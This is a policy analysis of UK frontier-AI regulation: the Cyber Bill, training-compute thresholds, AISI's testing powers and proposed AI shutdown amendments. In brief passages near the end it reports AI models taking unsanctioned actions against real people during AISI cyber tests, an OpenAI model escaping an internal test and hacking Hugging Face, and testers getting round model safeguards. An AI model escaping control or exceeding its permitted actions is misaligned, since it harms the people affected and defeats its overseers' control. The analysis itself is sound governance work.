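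The electricity company is the easiest to investigate. It operates an essential service, so it must report the incident and show that it took proportionate steps to manage the risk. Ofgem, the energy regulator, could demand its records, inspect its systems and order it to make changes. As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, for the most serious breaches. It would not be a defence that nobody had hacked the company, or that it had not built the agent.

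The Leeds firm is a harder case. If it has continuing control over the electricity company's systems, it may be providing a managed service. Clement-Jones proposed making that kind of access the test, which would have excluded firms that only sell and support software. But with 30 employees the firm is probably too small for those rules, so Ofgem would have to designate it as a critical supplier. If Ofgem designated it only after the power cut, the firm would have had no duty to breach when the power failed. Ofgem could still learn much about the firm's work from the electricity company's records.

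The ordinary critical supplier test fits the Chinese developer badly. The developer published the model online and may never have heard of the electricity company, so it is doubtful whether it "supplied" anything directly. The developer's own computers are also irrelevant, because the electricity company has a copy of the model that would keep working if the developer's servers failed.

Smith discusses almost the same case and thinks the government's amendment could bring both the open-weight model and its developer within the bill. The model presumably could not be covered, because a regulator can designate a company but not a model file. If Smith is right about the developer, officials could ask it for safety test results or make it run new tests.

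Getting a reply could be difficult, because a developer that gives its model away may have no office in Britain and no British income to fine. The government also planned to limit international sharing of information under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. An American developer's home authorities could therefore help with an investigation more easily than a Chinese developer's could.

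Ministers would have more success with the electricity company that uses the model. If they thought the developer posed a risk to national security, they might use a vendor-related direction to make the company stop using the developer's products. That would work without China's help. But a direction would not be appropriate for an ordinary programming mistake, and other users could keep running the same model.

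The result would be different if the electricity company had paid to use a closed model on the developer's own servers. The developer would be a direct supplier, and a failure of its servers could stop the agent, so the critical supplier test would fit fairly well. The developer could also correct the model for every customer. The bill therefore covers companies like OpenAI and Anthropic better than it covers developers of open-weight models, even though nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

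### Late action, broad discretion and missing models

The Cyber Bill requires essential services to manage risks from the outset, so an electricity company that let an untested agent control its network could be in breach before anything went wrong. Reporting near misses would also give regulators some warning. Both points partly answer the complaint from supporters of pre-release testing that incident rules start to work only after somebody has been harmed.

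But these precautions protect one service at a time. The electricity company can limit what its agent can access, but it can't examine how a foreign developer trained the model or order the developer to fix it. Learning from incidents works well for small, frequent failures. Aviation has become very safe partly by studying crashes, yet regulators still certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, Britain would need something similar to certification, which incident reports can't provide.

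The timetable supports Smith's complaint about scrutiny. UK Parliament's list of papers shows that the Lords Constitution Committee reported on the bill on 1 July and the committee on delegated powers on 21 July, about three months before the AI clause existed. Ministers added the vendor powers in August and published a memorandum justifying them on 25 August, a week before the Lords began detailed scrutiny in committee. The AI clause followed almost eight weeks later.

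Smith was slightly too pessimistic in expecting a single day for debate. MPs had another opportunity on 24 November, when they considered the Lords' amendments, although the Commons often has only a few hours at that stage for all of the Lords' changes.

Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The later regulations and consultation with industry also give people a chance to object before companies have to comply. These safeguards are useful, but they come after Parliament has granted the power. The government might have avoided much of the criticism by accepting a version of Mohamed's reporting amendments in February, when there was time to improve them.

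The most serious weakness concerns models that essential services don't use. If a criminal uses a model to help break into a hospital, the hospital has to report the attack, but the model's developer does not become a critical supplier because it did not supply the hospital. Much of the concern that autumn was about agents attacking organisations that had never bought them. Telecompaper's description of the government's clause refers to AI incidents in general, which is broad enough to include such a case, but Smith's description would exclude it because it depends on who uses the model.

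Some harms would fall outside both descriptions. A model that helps someone design a pathogen may never disrupt a computer system. A developer could also lose control of a model inside its own laboratory, where no customer depends on it. The bill also excludes parts of the state. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, service providers under the control of public authorities already have to follow the government's cyber security strategy. The written evidence to the committee described the exclusion of the public sector as an "accountability gap", but called for better reporting to Parliament rather than wider regulation.

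Part 3 of the bill lets ministers extend the rules to other sectors, and Westminster Brief lists this among the new powers of the Secretary of State. If the power is wide enough, ministers might one day declare the development of powerful AI models an essential activity and put duties directly on developers.

They would then need to decide which developers belonged to the sector. The bill uses megawatts to define which data centres it covers, and regulations on AI development would need an equivalent measure, such as revenue, test results or training compute.

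## Whether training compute still picks out the right models

A compute threshold can fail by covering more models than officials can examine, or by missing dangerous models that needed little compute. There is evidence of both problems from 2025 and 2026. Ministers could reduce the number of models covered by setting a higher threshold, but it would then miss more of the dangerous ones.

### How many models pass each threshold

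By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow through 2028.

They first projected the total compute that the world would use for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year and another at 6.3-fold, and they settled on about 4.1-fold, using a weighting they admit is subjective. They assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

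| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals, so they include old models that hardly anyone still uses. AISI's workload would depend more on new models. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives roughly 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, rising to 48 in 2028. Above 10^26, the number rises from roughly 17 to 34 over the same period.

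Kumar and Manning checked their method against the real counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% ranges. The match is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the data they used to fit the method included those years.

Epoch AI, the research institute whose database the earlier forecast used, published its own forecast a month later. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both rely on the same database. It covers only notable models, such as widely used or highly cited ones, so both forecasts probably miss some. They also count some models that will never be on sale in Britain.

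Epoch AI has also tried to list every model above 10^25 FLOP. It found 33, plus 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but might be above it. The list stops in mid-2025, which is too early to test the forecasts for 2026, but 33 models by then is on track for Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. The list includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model that is no longer at the frontier.

### Why compute and capability come apart

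Compute became a popular measure when most of a model's ability came from pre-training, the main training run on text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that this was convenient for regulators, who could track chips and electricity to see which companies were training large models and roughly predict the results from the size of the run.

That pattern faltered in February 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend, but OpenAI broke with it when it released the model that summer.

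The compute used in the largest training runs has nevertheless kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than the rate used so far, which was doubling every six months. Compute still matters a great deal, but four other factors now affect what a developer gets from it.

**More efficient algorithms.** Epoch tested whether it could estimate training compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute it already knew. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, so it was below the EU's threshold with scores typical of models above it. These estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither result proves much alone, but both fit the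 wider evidence that algorithms improve every year, an improvement that a FLOP count does not measure.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had further trained its V3 base model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to 71%. DeepSeek later disclosed that this took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million used to train V3.

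The EU and California both include reinforcement learning in their totals, but it added little to the count and produced a very large gain, at least in mathematics. Epoch's index of general capability suggests that the effect is broader. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Some of that gain comes from reasoning models doing more computation when people use them.

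*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) measured how accuracy changed with inference compute, the computation used to run a model, in 19 open models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with inference compute and then levelled off. On easier mathematics tests it levelled off below 10^16 FLOP, a billionth of the EU's training compute threshold, and on harder tests it kept rising for longer. Once accuracy had levelled off, more computation didn't help with problems that were too hard for the model.

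That is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that letting a weak model think for longer isn't enough to make it dangerous. But the models got only one attempt at each problem, and agents that try many approaches, use tools and check each other's work may do better.

The usual count excludes inference, and adding it would be difficult because the total would mostly measure how much the model was used. A model with 40 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it generates, so it would pass 10^25 FLOP after 125 trillion tokens, whether or not any of them were harmful.

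In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its R1 model as the teacher and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models as students. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 69.7% on AIME 2024, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. By the usual formula, the student's pre-training took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, about 24 times as much.

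That comparison overstates the benefit of distillation, because GPT-4o was not a reasoning model. A fairer comparison from the same tests is between two versions of one 32-billion-parameter base model. The version trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, while the version trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47%.

A distilled model's compute count includes only a small part of the compute used to produce its teacher and the teacher's answers. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission counts synthetic data generation as well as pre-training and fine-tuning. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its distilled models. If they averaged 10,000 tokens each, generating them and training the 14-billion-parameter student on them once would take roughly 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the student's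 total. The much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher normally counts only toward the teacher's total. If the teacher is a rival's closed model, the student's developer can't know how much compute was used to generate the answers.

*Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, most of which also start from somebody else's work. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, enlarge an existing one or reuse components of others. The resulting compute totals can be low. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting frontier models for national use, reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model under the EU's counting method, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The figure appears to cover only the developers' own training.

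### Four models under four rules

The next table compares four real models against the two compute thresholds, a capability test, and a revenue threshold of $500 million for the developer. A model meets the capability test if it gives an attacker serious help with hacking or biological weapons. The answers in that column are judgements, because no official test of this kind has been applied to all four models.

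| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Dangerous capability? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (US flagship) | Undisclosed; probably above 10^26 (estimate) | Almost certainly | Probably | Almost certainly | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 3 × 10^24 (estimate) | No | No | Uncertain | Unclear |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (small, distilled) | 1.6 × 10^24 (estimate) | No | No | Probably not | Unclear |
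| ESM3, largest version (biology) | 1.07 × 10^24 (reported) | No | No | Possibly | Almost certainly not |

Anthropic doesn't publish Fable's training compute, so Fable's entry is inferred from other models. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for an American flagship model of 2026, probably Claude Mythos 5. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of its capability index, and Anthropic is unlikely to have achieved that with less than 10^26 FLOP.

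The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP missed DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives V3's compute as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, and describes it as near the state of the art in August 2025. V3 is now well behind, but the threshold could also miss newer Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had hacking abilities that the best closed models had reached only six or seven months earlier. A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a model as capable as GLM-5.3 could easily be below the threshold.

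The distilled model is less worrying because it excels at school mathematics, which is of little use to a criminal, and a law would probably be right to ignore it. A revenue test would have to specify whose revenue counts, since DeepSeek did the distillation but Alibaba, a far richer company, trained the underlying model.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, judged that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation. They admit that this judgement was subjective, and they cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. The EU's rules miss ESM3 partly because its compute is low and partly because the Commission's guidelines cover models that generate language, whereas ESM3 generates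 proteins.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download. That can't be right, because the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, if it saw the data a little more than twice. The mistake matters because they say that even the smallest version is ten times above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose, when the downloadable version is probably well below that level.

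All four compute figures would be easy to check if developers published the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours they used. Meta published all three for Llama 3.1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish any of them for their best models. Epoch calls its estimates high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list, and it has no figure at all for eight. It labels its weakest estimates "speculative", meaning accurate within a factor of 30. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is a speculative 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so on that definition the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, to 1.5 × 10^27, which is well above California's.

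### A filter that ministers can move

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that a first filter doesn't need to be right every time. *Beyond Training* accepts this, calling thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Among the models in the table, a filter at 10^25 FLOP would select Fable for testing and exclude the distilled model, and both results look sensible.

The reply works less well for DeepSeek-V3 and ESM3. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would catch both, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 50 to 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. A separate threshold for biology would cover fewer extra models. President Biden's executive order set one at 10^23, which the largest ESM3 would have exceeded. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that compute correlates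 strongly with capability "for a given type of AI model". There is no reason to expect one threshold to suit both chatbots and protein-design models.

Ministers could also revise the threshold. Alexander Erben and three co-authors, including Lennart Heim, examined how to do this in another paper called *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research centre. They agree that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but still consider compute the best measure available before a model is released. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year, and aiming to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

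Erben and colleagues also explain why a review could lead to disagreement. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but a regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it, as is the possibility that society will learn to defend itself against an ability that once seemed alarming. Parliament would have to decide whether it wanted to monitor the newest models or control every model above a fixed level of danger. Compute is fairly good for identifying the newest models, but increasingly bad for identifying all the models that dangerous.

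Even for the first purpose, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 17 new models will pass it in 2026, which fits the target of 10 to 20, but 23 will pass it in 2027 and 34 in 2028. They suggest instead covering any model that uses at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They forecast that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35.

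Applying a moving threshold requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which its developer may keep secret. If the largest run is Grok 4's, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the forum's guess about Mythos 5 is right, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP couldn't tell whether the law applied to it.

The EU's experience also suggests that a power to revise the threshold achieves little unless it is used. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one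 and tens of models were about to pass the 10^25 threshold.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid much of this by changing what the law applies to. Most of the debate is about whether to regulate models or the uses people make of them. They argue that a frontier AI law should cover large developers. (Dean Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office, and it doesn't represent US policy.)

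The case for regulating developers rather than individual models is strong if the worry is theft or misuse inside a few laboratories before a model's release. Good security and an honest testing team protect against both for every model a company builds, so it makes little sense to require them when one training run passes 10^25 FLOP but not when the next falls just short. Developers would also no longer need to work out whether a heavily modified model counts as a new one.

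A company-level rule still needs a trigger. Revenue is easy to check, but it would miss a laboratory that has $5 billion from investors and no product to sell. Annual spending on AI research would cover that laboratory, although accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

Another option is to base the criterion on a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference together. A company running 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Its total would be the same whether it used that compute for one huge model or for more than a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP. The total would automatically include reinforcement learning, inference and any distillation the company did itself, so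 there would be much less reason to argue about what "training" means.

Labour promised to regulate a handful of companies, and this approach fits that promise better than any threshold for models. Lord Clement-Jones's clause would have allowed it, since a minister could have used any criterion that seemed relevant.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based rule would miss small developers with dangerous models. Any plausible company threshold would exempt the makers of ESM3 and a start-up that distilled a hacking tool from a larger company's model. The rule would also do nothing about an open-weight model once other people had changed it. A law could cover large developers by default and let a regulator add a small one whose model had shown a dangerous ability in tests. That combination would miss fewer dangerous models than a single compute threshold and would still exempt most small firms.

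### What British officials can find out

Any of these rules would apply mostly to models trained outside Britain. Malik's *70 Years of AI*, an analysis of Epoch's data up to 2025, attributes about two-thirds of frontier releases to the United States and 7% to the United Kingdom. The shares are rough because the data is a hand-picked selection of models, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns. Still, most British people use models from American companies.

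British officials can't check how much electricity a data centre in Tennessee uses. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, but no British law entitles ministers to a copy. Officials therefore have only what developers choose to disclose and what outsiders such as Epoch can estimate.

Estimates would be good enough for deciding which companies to contact, but a poor basis for a fine. If officials estimated that a company had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could claim that the real figure was 9 × 10^24, and officials would have no records to prove otherwise. Erben and colleagues suggest making developers report two calculations, one from their hardware and one from the model's size and data, so that a false figure is harder to invent. They would also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported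 compute. Britain could carry out these investigations on its own once a model is on sale, although a developer with an unusually good algorithm would look the same as one that had underreported its compute.

Estimating a model's training compute from its test scores would be pointless for legal purposes. Parliament would have chosen the compute threshold as a substitute for capability, and officials would be converting direct measurements of capability into FLOP, with an average error of a factor of two, to compare them with that threshold. If officials have only the test scores, they should use them to judge capability directly.

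A compute threshold is therefore worth having in Britain only if foreign developers have to declare their compute. A developer that sells access to British customers could simply state whether each model's compute, and the company's total for the year, was above or below the chosen thresholds. This would reveal much less to competitors than an exact count, and officials would no longer have to guess.

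## What powers the AI Security Institute would need, and over whom

Declarations of training compute would be useful only if somebody in government could act on them. AISI is the obvious candidate because it already tests frontier models, but it has no legal right to access them, so developers decide what to show it and when.

### Testing by agreement

The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes AISI's main task as testing new types of model for harmful capabilities, before and after release. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts and a budget of £80 million a year. The budget figure comes from a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December by Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she contrasted the budget with worldwide AI spending of more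 than £2 trillion.

That is 25,000 times as much, but testing a model costs far less than building one. A single training run is a fairer comparison. At the prices used earlier, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which is more than AISI's entire annual budget.

By October 2025, a little under two years after it opened, AISI had tested over 30 models, or about 15 a year, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Going by Kumar and Manning's forecasts, about 17 new models would pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and about 32 would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. At its earlier pace, AISI could test most of the models above California's threshold but only about half of those above the EU's. It may work faster now, but compulsory testing would take longer, because companies would need time to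 challenge its decisions.

Outsiders know little about how AISI chooses models. Narayan was asked in Parliament in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In September, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing, according to the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

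### Access granted, withheld and restored

Some developers refused to cooperate early on. *MPs on AI* reported that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The MPs thought this broke the agreement made at Bletchley and wanted the next government to name the developers responsible. Ministers could do that without a new law, and the threat of bad publicity might persuade some companies to cooperate. But Narayan's refusal to give a running commentary suggests that ministers would rather keep such matters private.

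By 2026 the arrangement was working better. In March Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release (Parallel Parliament). In September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

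That same month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the White House's request covered these models too, and called it the second blow to AISI in a month.

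On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal. AISI probably went without Anthropic's newest models for longer, since the company had held back Mythos 5.1 before the request became public.

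A British law requiring developers to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain might have helped with some of these models. The companies would have had to delay the British launches of Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models or go against the White House's wishes. But the law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A duty triggered by training compute could have covered Mythos 5.1, although Britain could have enforced it only through Anthropic's other business in the country.

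Access also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on what AISI finds. In a Lords exchange included in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, some of which could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

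Skilled testers can often get round a model's safeguards, so their success doesn't prove that the release was reckless. It also matters how much effort they needed and whether Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. But if AISI had thought the remaining danger too great, it could only have advised Anthropic to wait. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

Testing carries risks. On 4 August AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that AISI had changed its procedures as a result. If Parliament makes companies hand over models for testing, it should also settle who is liable when a model causes damage during a test. A duty to report serious incidents should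 apply to AISI as well as to the companies.

### The committee's ten gaps

Ministers have usually answered questions about powers for AISI by talking about how people use AI. When asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That doesn't really answer the question, because AISI's most valuable work happens before anyone uses the model. ControlAI maintains that the government had already promised, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to make AISI a statutory body.

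By autumn 2026 the government was less firm. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Senior officials gave evidence to the committee three weeks later, and Byrne said afterwards that they had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

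In *Guardrails for growth*, published the following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Five of the ten gaps the committee identified concern the period before a model's release. Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable, and officials have no legal right of access to models. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release, and nobody independent has to verify their safety claims. Too few controls apply to how developers train, contain and internally use unreleased models.

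The other five mostly concern what happens at release or afterwards. Companies have no general duty to report serious AI incidents, and the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also found weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models, and inadequate arrangements for compensating victims and protecting whistleblowers.

The committee's summary does not mention training compute. The "risk thresholds" in the first gap it identifies are levels of risk, not amounts of compute. The summary describes frontier AI as able to serve many purposes, but this is also true of many models that AISI will never have time to test. A right of access therefore still needs a rule for deciding which models it covers.

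One of the committee's five suggested approaches, a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, may not need such a rule. Parliament could impose that duty on every developer if the precautions required depended on the danger, much as British employers of every size must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable. A start-up with a harmless translation model would have little to do. But covering every developer works poorly for compulsory testing, because AISI has to decide in advance which models to spend its time on.

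The committee also wanted decisions about acceptable risk to be made by a government accountable to Parliament, and it called for Britain to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that AISI depends on. Both points are reasons to have AISI test models but give the power to stop them to someone else.

By custom, the government should reply within two months, by about 18 January 2027. The same two-month deadline applied to a report from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had asked in September for a single AI regulator (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had earlier tried to give ministers a power to stop AI systems in an emergency.

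### The last-resort amendments

Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Bill, NC12, had eleven other supporters by early June, including seven Labour MPs and two Conservatives. One of the Labour MPs, Chris Bloore, sits on the business committee. Lord Clement-Jones tabled a revised version in the Lords in August, and Parliament published its text on the 14th.

Both amendments would have allowed ministers to create a shutdown power through regulations, rather than granting it immediately. Ministers could then have used it in an emergency. Under both amendments, this meant that a minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. That risk could be large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life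 on a large scale.

This test, like Clement-Jones's separate clause on AISI's powers, covers only dangers that involve a computer network, so a general power to stop dangerous AI would need a wider definition.

In Clement-Jones's version, ministers could shut down data centres or AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale". That phrase covers systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers and operators of essential services. As with the Cyber Bill's critical suppliers, the test depends on who uses a system, not on its training compute.

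The two amendments treat unreleased models differently. Under Sobel's definition, an emergency had to involve an AI system available to the public or to essential services. Clement-Jones's also included any AI system operating from a data centre. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If that had happened in a British data centre with catastrophic consequences, Clement-Jones's amendment could have applied, but Sobel's could have applied only if the model was already available to the public or to essential services. Neither amendment would have let a British minister shut down a data centre in the United States.

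Both amendments would have required data centres that train or run AI to prepare for a shutdown, with the right equipment, secure communication channels and regular exercises. Clement-Jones's would also have placed similar duties on companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. The company duties are useful because a minister who wants to stop a model running on American servers would probably have to ask the company to cut off British users. Switching off a shared British data centre could also take hospital records offline and cause some of the harm the minister was trying to prevent.

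Clement-Jones also added penalties of up to two years in prison for breaking the rules on preparation. But the text doesn't expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order itself. Ministers could perhaps add that offence through regulations. Inserting the penalties also changed the numbering, so the safeguards for companies, including their right to go to the High Court, now refer to the subsection on prison sentences instead of the one on closing premises.

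A minister who gave a shutdown order would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. That is a sensible check on a power that has to be used quickly, but it would be a poor way to control routine testing, which needs published criteria and a normal right of appeal.

### Matching powers to criteria

Officials know very little about a model before it is trained and much more once millions of people use it. The best criterion for each power therefore depends on when officials would exercise that power.

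| Power | What officials can know by then | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Planned compute and the company's earlier models | Planned training compute, or the company's total compute |
| Testing before release | Actual compute and the developer's own test results | Compute or capability |
| Controls on internal use | Test results so far, and what systems the model can reach | Capability and access |
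| Order to delay a release | Results from AISI or another independent tester | A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards |
| Incident report | What went wrong | The incident, for a defined group of companies |
| Shutdown | Number of users, dependent services and harm under way | Scale of deployment for preparation, actual danger for the order |

Compute has the clearest advantage as a criterion for notification, because a developer knows how much it plans to use before training begins. Officials could use the notices to plan AISI's work for the following year, which they can't do if they first hear of a model a fortnight before its release.

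Compute is a reasonable way to choose most of the models that AISI tests before release, but AISI should also be able to ask for a smaller model if the developer's own results are worrying. Either criterion alone would miss some dangerous models. AISI should not have to prove that a model is dangerous before getting access to it, as Clement-Jones's separate amendment on AISI's powers would have required.

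Compulsory testing needs a time limit so that a shortage of testers can't delay a harmless model indefinitely. If a developer can't sell a model until AISI has finished testing it, AISI in effect has the power to license models, as in Baroness Kidron's red lines. Parliament could give AISI 30 days, for example, after which the developer could sell the model unless the tests had revealed a serious danger.

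Training compute would be a poor reason to delay a model's release. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP may be safe, and its developer should not lose months of sales because of how much compute it used. Whoever orders a delay should have to name the danger and show the evidence for it.

Metreweli wanted independent researchers to have access to advanced models before commercial release, and her recommendations covered open-weight models. A right of access matters more before an open release than before a closed one, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, AISI can download and test the model without permission, but too late to prevent the release. The right is harder to enforce, however, against a foreign developer with no business in Britain.

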